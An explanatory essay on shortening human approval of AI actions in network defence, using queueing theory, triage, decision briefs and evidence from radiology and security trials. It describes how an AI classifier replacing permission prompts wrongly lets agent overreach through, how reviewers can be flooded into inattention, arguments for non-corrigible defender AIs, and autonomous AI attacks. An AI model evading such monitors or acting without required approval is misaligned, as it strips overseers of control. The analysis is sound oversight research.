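# Speeding Up Human Approval of AI Actions with Triage, Decision Briefs and Pooled Overseers

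## What approval latency is and why it matters in defence

A deferential AI takes consequential actions only after a human has agreed to them. It submits a request for one action or a plan of several, and an overseer (a person with the authority to decide) approves, rejects or changes the request. Approval latency is the time from when the AI is ready to propose an action to when the overseer's answer takes effect.

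For much office work the delay is only a nuisance, but in computer defence it gives an intruder who has broken into one machine time to break into others. The intruder may also be running an AI that doesn't have to wait for approval. An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, described this imbalance using the military's decision cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The writer argued that AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost nothing, but that the safeguard of having a person decide holds the whole cycle to human speed, while an opponent without that safeguard can move orders of magnitude faster.

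### An old worry in alignment research

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, took up the problem years before attackers had AI agents. One proposal is the approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. With this design, nobody has to write down a goal and get it exactly right. An inattentive overseer would produce a listless agent rather than the hostile one that a badly specified goal might produce. However, the agent acts only when an action looks good both to it and to the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of its decisions.

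This agent never has to stop and ask, though, because it predicts the overseer's answer, which takes only machine time. A deferential AI has to get the actual answer from a person, who may be busy or asleep. Asking protects against an AI that misunderstands its overseer, but it also causes the delay.

The strategy-stealing assumption in alignment research bears on whether a side that waits for human approval can compete with one that doesn't. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. Humans who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources should then keep about 99 per cent of the influence. Its proponents offered this as a rough approximation and listed eleven ways it might fail. One of them is recklessness, where a side that accepts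 risks its opponent refuses has options the opponent cannot copy, and acting without human approval seems to be such an option.

Some critics of the assumption object that certain moves benefit only the side that makes them first, and a player who copies is always one move behind. Defenders answer that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy exists, and that a large majority can often stop a small minority without imitating it. Other critics see a conflict between competitiveness and corrigibility, which is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI that follows its user's wishes will also follow the user's mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit. The usual answer is that the AI should do what the user would want on reflection. This is little help to a deferential AI in an emergency, because it needs actual approval from a person who has had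 no time to reflect.

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes argued that in many scenarios good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and partly because people would not trust the good ones enough. One of the few remedies Byrnes thought might work is a friendly AGI that is not corrigible. Those scenarios are far larger than an attack on one company's network, but they show that if people cannot answer approval requests in time, the pressure grows to build a defender that doesn't wait for them.

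### A request at 3 a.m.

Suppose that at 3 a.m. an AI defending a hospital's network finds signs that an intruder controls the medication-order server, where doctors enter prescriptions and nurses look up who gets what dose. The AI asks to disconnect the server, but the overseer on call is an engineer who is asleep at home.

Disconnecting the server by mistake can harm patients. If the suspicious signs came from a supplier doing night maintenance under an unfamiliar account, the engineer has cut the wards off from their medication orders for nothing. The nurses fall back on paper, and some doses come late or twice. Approving the disconnection too late lets the attack spread. The intruder takes passwords from the server and uses them on the next machine, so by the time the engineer agrees, the hospital loses its medication orders and still has an intruder on another machine. A Cipher Brief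 article sensibly recommends different rules for reversible and irreversible actions, but this action is hard to classify because reconnecting the server may take only minutes, while the harm from a missed insulin dose can't be undone.

The hospital could arrange the engineer's part in several ways, and people tend to call all of them "human in the loop". Under approval, the server stays connected until the engineer says yes. Under a veto, the AI announces that it will disconnect the server in, say, two minutes, and does so unless the engineer objects. An approval screen with a timer that defaults to yes is therefore a veto, because the AI goes ahead if the engineer doesn't respond. If the engineer is asleep, a two-minute veto leaves the decision to the AI. Under advance rules, managers decide months earlier that the AI may disconnect any server that shows certain signs, and the engineer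 reads about it in the morning. Whether an AI that acts on such rules is still deferential is a separate question.

Veto and advance rules both avoid the wait, because the AI can act while the human is silent. Under approval, the hospital loses time if the engineer is asleep, but a person decides each case. Teams can still prepare by agreeing beforehand who will decide. Kinchlow (2026), in *Google Warns of Faster AI Cyberattacks*, advised IT teams to know who can isolate a compromised machine when an alert arrives. This leaves the decision itself open and saves the minutes an engineer might otherwise spend looking for someone senior enough to approve the action.

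### The six stages of the wait

Approval latency is a sum of six stages, and a measure that works on one of them may do nothing for the others.

| Stage | At the hospital | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the request | The AI gathers its evidence and writes up what it wants to do | Faster software, a simpler request |
| Waiting in the queue | The request sits behind others meant for the same engineer | Triage, pooled overseers |
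| Getting a person's attention | The phone rings, the engineer wakes up and logs in | Round-the-clock rotations, parallel approvers |
| Reading | The engineer takes in what the AI has found | Decision briefs |
| Judging | The engineer weighs the evidence against the harm to the wards | Decision briefs with ready-made options, in part |
| Carrying out the answer | The AI disconnects the server | Technical groundwork laid beforehand |

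Triage means sorting requests by urgency and risk to decide which ones a human sees and in what order. It moves the medication server's request to the front of the queue, so the requests that were ahead of it wait longer. Pooled overseers share one queue, so the next free person takes the next request, and if the pool works in shifts, someone is available at 3 a.m. Parallel approvers are several people who judge the same request at the same time. This saves time if the first answer counts, but it lengthens the wait if everyone has to agree, because the request is held until the slowest approver answers. A decision brief is a short AI-written document that states the situation, the evidence, the options and usually a recommendation. It takes a little time to prepare but shortens reading. It may also shorten judging, though very quick decisions may be a sign that the engineer has stopped judging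 the requests.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose the AI prepares its request in 5 seconds, the request waits 4 minutes behind others, the engineer needs 6 minutes to wake up and log in, 1 minute to read and 2 minutes to judge, and the disconnection takes 15 seconds. The total is 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. A brief that halves the reading time saves 30 seconds, less than 4 per cent. Having an overseer already at a desk with an empty queue removes the 10 minutes in which no one is thinking about the request, which is three quarters of the total. Judging then makes up more than half of the remaining 200 seconds, but shortening it takes much more care.

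### How fast the attacks run

How long the engineer has to decide depends on how fast the intruder moves. Several security firms published intrusion timings in 2026, but they measured quite different things.

The most useful measure for the hospital is breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and first move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes. By its account, this was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout it observed took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began stealing data within four minutes of first access.

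The 13-minute wait in the example can be too long even when the average breakout time is 29 minutes. Breakout time is measured from the break-in, while approval latency is measured from the moment the AI is ready to propose an action. Before that, the AI has to detect the intruder and work out what is going on. If that takes 20 minutes, the engineer has 9 left, and an answer after 13 minutes comes too late. A few slow intrusions can also raise the average considerably, so it is quite possible that more than half of intruders take less than 29 minutes. No arrangement that involves waking an engineer will stop the intruder who needs only 27 seconds.

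Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, gives a more startling figure of eleven organisations compromised in 26 seconds. As Kinchlow noted, Google was citing other research, and the figure goes back to GreyNoise, a firm that studies attackers through a network of sensors. On 31 August an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began using AI to build exploits for PaperCut, a program that manages printing in schools and offices. The next morning hundreds of AI agents began attacking a prepared list of targets. They got into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour, and eventually compromised 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries.

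The 26 seconds measure first entry across many victims at once, after almost 18 hours of preparation, so they are weak evidence of how quickly any one victim lost its network. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain administrator control over a whole network at only 12 organisations, which took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school. Eight of the 440 installations belonged to health or social care providers. The attacker harvested credentials at three of these but did not gain full control of any. So in this campaign, an overseer who answered within a few minutes could have contained most of the damage inside a network, provided the defender noticed the entry promptly.

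The attacker in the same campaign faced approval latency too. The GreyNoise timeline shows that about 80 minutes into the preparation, the attacker received a prompt for permission to continue. But attackers can get through much of this waiting before the victim knows anything is happening. Defenders also had more time than the speed of the attack suggests, because PaperCut had released patches on 27 August, more than four days before the main wave. If a deferential AI had asked that day to install the patch, its overseer would have had until the following week to answer. Kinchlow pointed out that a finished patch can sit in a queue until the next maintenance window. For victims with a patch in such a queue, the most important approval was the one to install it, and they had days to give it.

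Microsoft's figure is the vaguest of the set. In its yearly security report, dated 1 October, the company said that AI had cut from days to minutes the time attackers need to find credentials, move between machines and take data out. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports that the company also said attackers were using existing methods at greater speed and scale. "Days to minutes" describes a trend and is too imprecise to set a deadline by. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a single intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attacker planted web shells, small scripts that give remote control of a server, on three servers within 13 minutes. The engineer in the 800-second example would have given approval just after the third web shell was planted.

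CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft sell security products, as do most of the other firms that publish such numbers. Microsoft's report recommended investing in AI-based defences, and Google accompanied its own with *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that promotes its AI Threat Defense product. These commercial interests give readers reason to expect the fastest cases in the headlines, but they are a weaker reason to doubt that the cases happened. The PaperCut campaign has some corroboration, since SC Media reported that a second firm, Blackpoint, had observed it separately.

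Few reported AI attacks are carried out by an AI acting alone. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of published reports, lists 289 attacks since January 2023 in which the attacker used AI or probably did. The AI ran 25 of them on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a human in the other 197. The combined share of autonomous and semi-autonomous attacks is growing quickly, from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. The record includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote up, and it may overrepresent autonomous attacks because they are more newsworthy than well-written phishing emails.

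JadePuffer, a ransomware operation that the cloud security firm Sysdig described in July 2026, shows how quickly an AI agent can correct a failed step in an attack. The agent tried to plant an administrator account on a server, but the login failed. According to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack*, the agent traced the failure to a fault in how it had generated the password hash, switched to another method and completed the task within 31 seconds. It went on to encrypt 1,342 configuration records. Sysdig later qualified the word "autonomous". McCann's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (2026) reports that a human had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied credentials stolen earlier. That involvement doesn't change the 31-second figure, because the agent corrected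 the failed login without help.

This figure affects how a defender should request approval. If the hospital's AI blocks one route and the intruder finds another half a minute later, the AI needs a second approval, and perhaps a third. Even in the quick version of the example, where each answer takes 200 seconds, the intruder has time to switch routes six times while the AI waits for the next approval. A request that covers a plan ("disconnect this server, and if the same account appears on the pharmacy server, disconnect that too") requires one wait, while step-by-step approval requires several. But it also gives the engineer more to read and judge at 3 a.m., and more chances to make a mistake.

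The 26-second figure matters little to a single hospital but a good deal to anyone who guards many networks. Suppose one security company protected all eleven of those first victims and its AI sent an approval request for each. The requests would arrive about every two and a half seconds. One engineer who spent three minutes reading and judging each would finish after 33 minutes, by which time the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures would have moved to another machine.

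## Choosing which requests a human sees, and in what order

When an engineer has eleven requests waiting, an AI that has already gone through them can help choose which to handle first by moving urgent ones to the front of the queue. People call this kind of ordering "triage", but they also use the word for filtering, which takes requests out of the queue and lets software settle them, and for grouping, which combines many small requests into one plan. A human still makes every decision with ordering and grouping, but not with filtering.

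### Ordering the queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives exact answers for simple cases. Suppose one overseer gets 24 requests an hour at random moments and needs an average of 2 minutes for each, though many take less and a few take much longer (an exponential distribution). The requests take up 48 minutes of every hour, so the overseer's utilisation, the share of working time spent on requests, is 0.8. The average request still waits 8 minutes before the overseer opens it, because requests arrive in clumps and the overseer's free time falls between them.

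Now let the urgent tenth go first. Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, a set of lecture notes, derives the new waits from what stands in front of each request. An urgent request waits for the overseer to finish whatever is already open, which takes $R$ minutes on average, and then for any urgent requests that came earlier. If urgent requests take up a share $\rho_1$ of the overseer's time and wait $W_1$ minutes on average, clearing the earlier ones takes $\rho_1 W_1$ minutes. So $W_1 = R + \rho_1 W_1$. An ordinary request waits for everything ahead of it and also for every urgent request that arrives later and overtakes it. With $\rho$ for total utilisation, the two averages are

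$$W_1 = \frac{R}{1-\rho_1} \qquad W_2 = \frac{R}{(1-\rho_1)(1-\rho)}$$

In the example, the overseer is busy when 80 per cent of requests arrive, with an average of 2 minutes left on the current one, so $R$ is 0.8 × 2, or 1.6 minutes. Urgent requests take up 8 per cent of the overseer's time, so they wait an average of 1.6/0.92, or 1.7 minutes. The others wait an average of 1.6/(0.92 × 0.2), or 8.7 minutes.

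If urgent requests can also interrupt the request an overseer is reading, they wait only for other urgent requests, for about 10 seconds. This assumes that the overseer can return to a half-read request without losing any time. The lecture notes *The M/G/1 priority system* suggest that switching may be fairly easy where the work is mainly labour. That is probably too optimistic for an engineer interrupted halfway through the evidence about a server, who will have to reread some of it.

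| Rule | Average wait, urgent | Average wait, others |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 8 min | 8 min |
| Urgent first, no interruption | 1.7 min | 8.7 min |
| Urgent first, may interrupt | 10 s | 8.9 min |
| No interruption, triage misses one urgent request in ten | 2.4 min | 8.6 min |
| May interrupt, triage misses one urgent request in ten | 1 min | 8.8 min |

Going first saves each urgent request more than six minutes and delays each of the others by only about 42 seconds, because the delay is spread across nine of them. Virtamo states the general rule, Kleinrock's conservation law. If each class's wait is weighted by the share of the overseer's time that the class takes up, the total is the same whatever the order of service. So each urgent request gains less as more requests count as urgent. If half of them do, they wait 2.7 minutes and the rest wait more than 13. If all eleven requests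 from the eleven attacked customers are equally urgent, ordering them doesn't help, and the last one still waits half an hour.

The law does not apply to rules that sort requests by how long they take to judge. If the overseer always opens the quickest request first, the average wait in the example falls from 8 minutes to 3.8, according to the figures in *The M/G/1 priority system*. But a request that takes 10 minutes to judge then waits about 30 minutes. Requests often take long to judge because the evidence conflicts or the action could do a lot of harm, so this would be a bad rule for the hospital.

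Ordering also works only if the overseer can keep up with the requests. If 36 requests arrive an hour and the overseer can handle only 30, the urgent ones still wait only a little over two minutes, but the backlog of ordinary ones grows by six an hour, and the overseer never gets to some of them. A deferential AI doesn't act without an answer, so leaving a request unanswered has the same effect as rejecting it, even though no one decided to reject it.

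The last two rows of the table show the effect of triage mistakes. An urgent request that the AI fails to recognise waits with the ordinary ones for almost nine minutes. If interruption is allowed and the AI misses one urgent request in ten, the average urgent wait rises from 10 seconds to a minute. That average is a poor guide for a defender because nearly all of it comes from the missed requests. The overseer opens the other urgent requests almost at once, but each missed one gives an intruder almost nine extra minutes to move on.

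### What radiology has measured

Hospitals have used AI for years to order queues of medical images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first software that moves scans with signs of a stroke up the radiologist's reading list. FDA researchers Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) later modelled how much time such software saves in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, using the average accuracy of 82 authorised products. On average, these products flagged 95 per cent of the images that showed the disease and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of those that didn't. The paper mentions sorting cybersecurity threats as another use for the same mathematics.

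In an example from Thompson and colleagues, one radiologist needs 10 minutes per image, a tenth of the patients have the disease, and the radiologist may interrupt other readings for flagged images. At a utilisation of 0.8, triage saves the average diseased patient about 36 minutes. Thompson and colleagues also say it saves about an hour in a clinic this busy, but that seems inconsistent with their own settings, because the average wait without triage is only 40 minutes. In a quiet clinic, at a utilisation of 0.3, triage saves about 2 minutes, and adding a second radiologist reduces the saving further. So an organisation gains much more from ordering requests when it has too few overseers than when it has plenty.

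In the same settings, about half of the flagged images are false alarms, because healthy patients are much more common than diseased ones. Even so, the average wait in the urgent lane is under 2 minutes. The 5 per cent of diseased patients whom the software misses wait about 49 minutes, and they account for more than half of the total waiting time among diseased patients. A defender should therefore accept quite a few false alarms in the urgent lane to avoid a miss.

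Results from real hospitals are more mixed. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an analysis by Momin and colleagues of 38 studies, in which software that reordered the reading list cut turnaround time by 43.7 per cent, while software that only displayed an alert beside the list cut it by 7.6 per cent. If that carries over to approval queues, moving an urgent request to the top would save much more time than marking it with a red label.

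Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, ran a much stricter test. Five English hospital trusts switched AI prioritization on and off at random from day to day, over 93,326 chest X-rays. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan, the next step for a suspicious X-ray, was 53 days in both groups. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with AI prioritization and 46 without, a difference that chance can easily explain. In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Woznitza said the bottleneck came after the report, in telling the patient and finding a scan appointment and a clinic slot.

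As with the six stages of approval latency, a saving in one stage can be too small to notice in the total. A faster queue usually helps a network defender more than a lung clinic, because the AI can disconnect a server seconds after the engineer agrees. But if the wards have to print their medication lists before the AI disconnects the server, the hospital also has a slow last stage, which a faster queue will not shorten.

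A Singapore hospital reported far larger gains. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. Four weeks later, the radiologists read the same films in an order set by AI, with AI-drafted reports. The median turnaround fell from 563 minutes to 19 for critical films and from 672 minutes to 64 for normal ones. Ordering alone cannot explain both drops, since it would have made the normal films wait longer. The drafts cut the median time per report from 2 minutes to about half a minute, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the drafts from that of the ordering. They also counted turnaround from the start of a reading session, so the length of the sessions affects the figures. The difference between critical and normal films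 within the second session is better evidence for ordering, but only 28 of the films were critical.

### Letting software settle some requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started with these permission prompts switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, most of them broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode, which became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, replaces the prompts with a filter.

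Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a series of checks that starts with allow rules. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead at once. Edits inside the user's project, which are easy to review and undo, also go ahead at once. Users can add their own narrow rules, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the remaining checks.

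Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate AI model that judges the proposed action. It first gives a fast yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final answer. After a final block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

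The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. Anthropic also removed the files and web pages that the agent had read, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, a classifier that received all this material was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the commands let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

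This design would not transfer easily to the hospital. A classifier given the user's request can check whether an action stays within it, but the decision to disconnect the medication server depends on evidence of an intrusion. Without that evidence, the classifier cannot determine whether the disconnection is justified. But the evidence consists of logs and files from machines the intruder may control, so including it gives the intruder a way to influence the classifier's answer.

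Anthropic measured errors on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases in which an agent overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions let through | Data theft let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also reverses some correct blocks. The 17 per cent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could well be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. Later in 2026 the safety company Apollo Research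 attacked auto mode with artificial cases. The classifier's miss rate on these fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were more malicious than an ordinary agent's mistakes, so these results are not comparable with the 17 per cent.

If 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous and the filter sends everything it blocks to a human, then at these rates the overseer gets about 12 requests with both stages, and roughly 2 dangerous actions go ahead unseen. With the fast stage alone, the overseer gets about 93 requests, and less than one dangerous action goes ahead unseen on average. At 2 minutes per request, the reviews take about 25 minutes with both stages, three hours with the fast stage alone, and 33 hours with no filter. An organisation that wants human approval to be a real safeguard can use the fast stage alone, the more cautious setting, if it has the staff.

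An action that passes the filter is in effect approved without a human decision. In the example, no human agreed to the two dangerous actions or to the 986 harmless ones that passed with them. An AI behind this kind of filter defers to humans only on the requests that reach them. This does no harm when the filter passes only actions without consequences, such as reading a file, but someone has to decide which actions those are.

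A filter can also be set up to reject requests but never approve them. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends an automated first check that removes requests which break the organisation's policies, so that reviewers get the ambiguous ones. With this kind of filter, the AI still does nothing consequential without a human's consent. However, the filter may wrongly reject a request to stop a real intruder, and the overseer won't know the request was made.

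The same guidance sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk ones run but an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. If no reviewer answers in time, AWS advises passing the request to someone else or falling back on a safe default. The medication server may have no safe default, since both leaving it connected and disconnecting it can hurt patients.

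Anthropic argues that the classifier should be compared with what people actually do when prompts appear. In its trial with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked far more planted dangerous commands than the people did. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they gave the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the hospital's server is a clear example of such infrastructure.

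### Grouping many small requests into one plan

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent presents. Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex and that they examine plans more closely. This may well be true. A plan describes a purpose, which users can compare with what they wanted, while a prompt to run one command mid-task gives them little to disagree with.

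But the two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose people object to 3 per cent of individual steps, independently, and reject any plan containing a step they object to. They would then reject about 39 per cent of sixteen-step plans without paying more attention to each step. Anthropic didn't report the average number of steps per plan, so this explanation can't be ruled out. Plans also tend to come early in a task, when users are still working out what they want, and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers a different library, for example. Most single prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval.

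Neither figure shows whether people reject the *right* plans. A user who rejected 39 per cent of plans at random would produce the same statistic. To find out, researchers would have to put known faults into plans and into separate prompts, then count how many of the faults people catch in each.

The queueing formula shows that grouping steps saves time only if the overseer can judge them faster together than apart. Suppose that the hospital's AI in the earlier example needs three steps approved in turn. Each step waits 8 minutes and takes 2 to judge, so the three take 30 minutes in all. Now suppose that the AI submits every group of three steps as one plan. If the overseer can judge a plan in 4 minutes instead of 6, utilisation falls from 0.8 to 0.53, the plan waits less than 5 minutes, and the whole process takes less than 9. If judging the plan still takes 6 minutes, utilisation stays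 at 0.8, the plan waits 24 minutes, and the total is again 30 minutes.

That might be possible because the overseer has to learn the background only once, and steps that look odd by themselves can make sense together. But the overseer may also be faster because they don't read the later steps carefully, in which case grouping has become a kind of filtering. The AI may also find something unexpected halfway through the plan. If the intruder has moved to the pharmacy server and the plan covered only the medication server, the AI has to ask again. Treating the first approval as covering the second server would be much the same mistake Anthropic's classifier made when it took consent to one thing as consent to another.

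### When more requests make oversight worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who gets tired, whereas the examples so far assumed one who is equally careful with every request. Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them deliberately hard cases, and labelled each as safe, in need of approval, or to be blocked. Fixed rules and an AI model gave every action a risk score, and actions scoring above a threshold went to the reviewer. Letting a forbidden action through counted as fifty times worse than sending the reviewer a safe one. With a reviewer who never tires, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything.

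Turan then made the reviewer's reliability depend on the number of requests already handled. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity. After that, each request lowers its chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25 requests, sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57 per cent of the dangerous ones through. The best policy at that capacity sent 64 per cent of the actions and let 42 per cent of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72 per cent of the actions and let 22 per cent of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39 per cent when the reviewer received every action.

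The reviewers are simulated, and as Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the assumption that they tire in this way. The curve isn't based on any real person's performance, and the simulated reviewer never takes a break. The percentages also wouldn't apply to ordinary traffic, because two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. The model does show that an overseer's attention can be a limited supply, so that a request for a harmless action uses some of it up even if the overseer answers correctly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise include oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene among the failures they examine in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government.

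Turan's idea comes from research on learning to defer, in which a machine-learning system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. Most of that work treats the expert's accuracy as fixed. According to Turan, a method called FALCON instead uses fatigue curves based on psychology. Another method, DeCCaF, keeps each expert's error rate fixed but accounts for how serious different mistakes are and how many cases each expert can handle. Both suggest that triage should depend on the state of the queue as well as on the request. A borderline request might go to the overseer at nine in the morning but have to wait for a colleague at the end of a long shift.

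When a human must approve every consequential action, an AI with a tired overseer can group the borderline requests, delay the ones that can wait, or ask for another reviewer, but it can't approve any of them itself. In Turan's model, three reviewers who share the 125 actions get about 42 each. Each has a capacity of 50, so none becomes unreliable, and sending everything is again the safest policy.

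Triage by risk also needs some agreement about what is risky. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict compliance reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because a model played these roles, human reviewers may agree more or less. Still, a hospital that asks an AI to put the riskiest requests first should decide beforehand whether an hour without medication orders is a greater risk than a possible intruder. An adversary can also deliberately trigger so many harmless requests that the overseer has stopped reading by the time the dangerous one arrives.

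## AI-written briefs and recommended options

An overseer who receives a request must first find out what has happened, which can take longer than the decision itself. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in the security centre of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as ordinary analysts. Analysts spent much of each shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting, and only a small fraction of it deciding whether alerts were real intrusions. With a decision brief, the AI gathers the information beforehand, so the overseer can start from the findings.

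### The parts of a brief

A full brief has seven parts, though many briefs leave some of them out.

| Part | What it tells the overseer | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What has happened, and when | The overseer has to piece it together from logs |
| Evidence | The records behind each claim | The overseer has to take the AI's word for it |
| Assumptions | What the AI took for granted without checking | A guess looks like a finding |
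| Options | The possible actions, including waiting | The overseer can only accept or refuse |
| Forecast consequences | What each option would probably lead to | The overseer has to work out the harm at 3 a.m. |
| Recommendation | The option that looks best to the AI, and why | The overseer has to compare the options alone |
| Confidence | The estimated chance that the AI is right | A guess and a near certainty look the same |

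Briefs that recommend one option are much older than AI. In *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, a US Army memorandum, Lerch (1942) told staff officers to work on a problem until the commander had only to approve or disapprove. (*Completed Staff Work* (2018), a blog post that reprints the memo, notes that some people credit it to a Canadian brigadier instead.) The officer was to bring "a single proposed action", the best of all those considered, without long explanations. The commander could then adopt the officer's views by signing.

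Presenting only the recommended option saves the commander a lot of time, but it hides the options the officer rejected. Lerch's safeguard was a final test in which officers asked themselves whether they would sign the paper and stake their professional reputation on it. An AI has no career to lose, so a hospital needs some other safeguard, such as a record of how often the AI's past recommendations turned out to be right.

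*The Decision Packet* (2026), a programmer's account of collecting AI agents' questions on one page, adds practical rules. The page marks the recommended option but never selects it in advance, so nobody can mistake an untouched page for a decision. It also ties each answer to the exact text the reader saw. If the AI later changes the target or the stated consequences, the old answer no longer counts. At the hospital, this rule would stop the AI from treating approval of one plan as approval of a revised one.

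The programmer also found that a brief can have all the right parts and still be useless. One packet of fifteen questions got no answers because the AI had written it in internal codes and jargon. After a rewrite in plain language, the programmer answered all fifteen in one sitting.

### What analysts do with a draft

The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built for the university searches the logs, looks up suspicious addresses and drafts a report, but it can't change anything on the network. Six analysts used it on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. It saved its heaviest users an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time per alert. That estimate depends on the analysts' recollection of how long the manual work takes, and they chose which alerts to give the assistant.

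The analysts kept all or part of the draft's text in 98 of the 108 reports, but they struck out the recommended action in 34. So they often accepted the investigation but decided for themselves what to do. For example, the assistant called 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from the same kind of network tunnel, which students at the university often set up. The analysts knew this, but the assistant couldn't look it up.

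However, nearly all of the analysts' corrections scaled back what the assistant had proposed. They removed actions but never added any, and they never changed a verdict from harmless to malicious. Perhaps the assistant was overcautious and missed nothing. But nobody independently rechecked the alerts, so the assistant and the analysts may both have missed some attacks. Overseers can easily question what a brief says, but to find out what the AI failed to look for, they have to go back to the logs, which takes up the time the brief was meant to save.

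Analysts also wanted evidence they could check at a glance. At first the assistant reported its lookups as text. Because a language model can make up a result, one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it consulted. Analysts brought the assistant three alerts in the four weeks before this change and 105 in the nine weeks after. Other things also changed during those months, but the researchers, who were in the room, saw the analysts' attitude shift when the screenshots were added.

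A screenshot proves only that a source contains certain information, which may be irrelevant. In one case, an alert mentioned malware only as background. The assistant looked it up and wrongly reported that it had been on the university's machine.

### Trials with security analysts

Microsoft has run several randomised trials of its own security assistants. Microsoft (2024) found that experienced professionals with the assistant were 7 per cent more accurate than those without it, and it also reported that their incident summaries contained 49 per cent more facts. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with the assistant were about 35 per cent more accurate and took 30 per cent less time. In a trial with 149 novices, the assistant made them about 26 per cent faster. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and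 Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cautions that this trial was a company's unblinded test of its own product.

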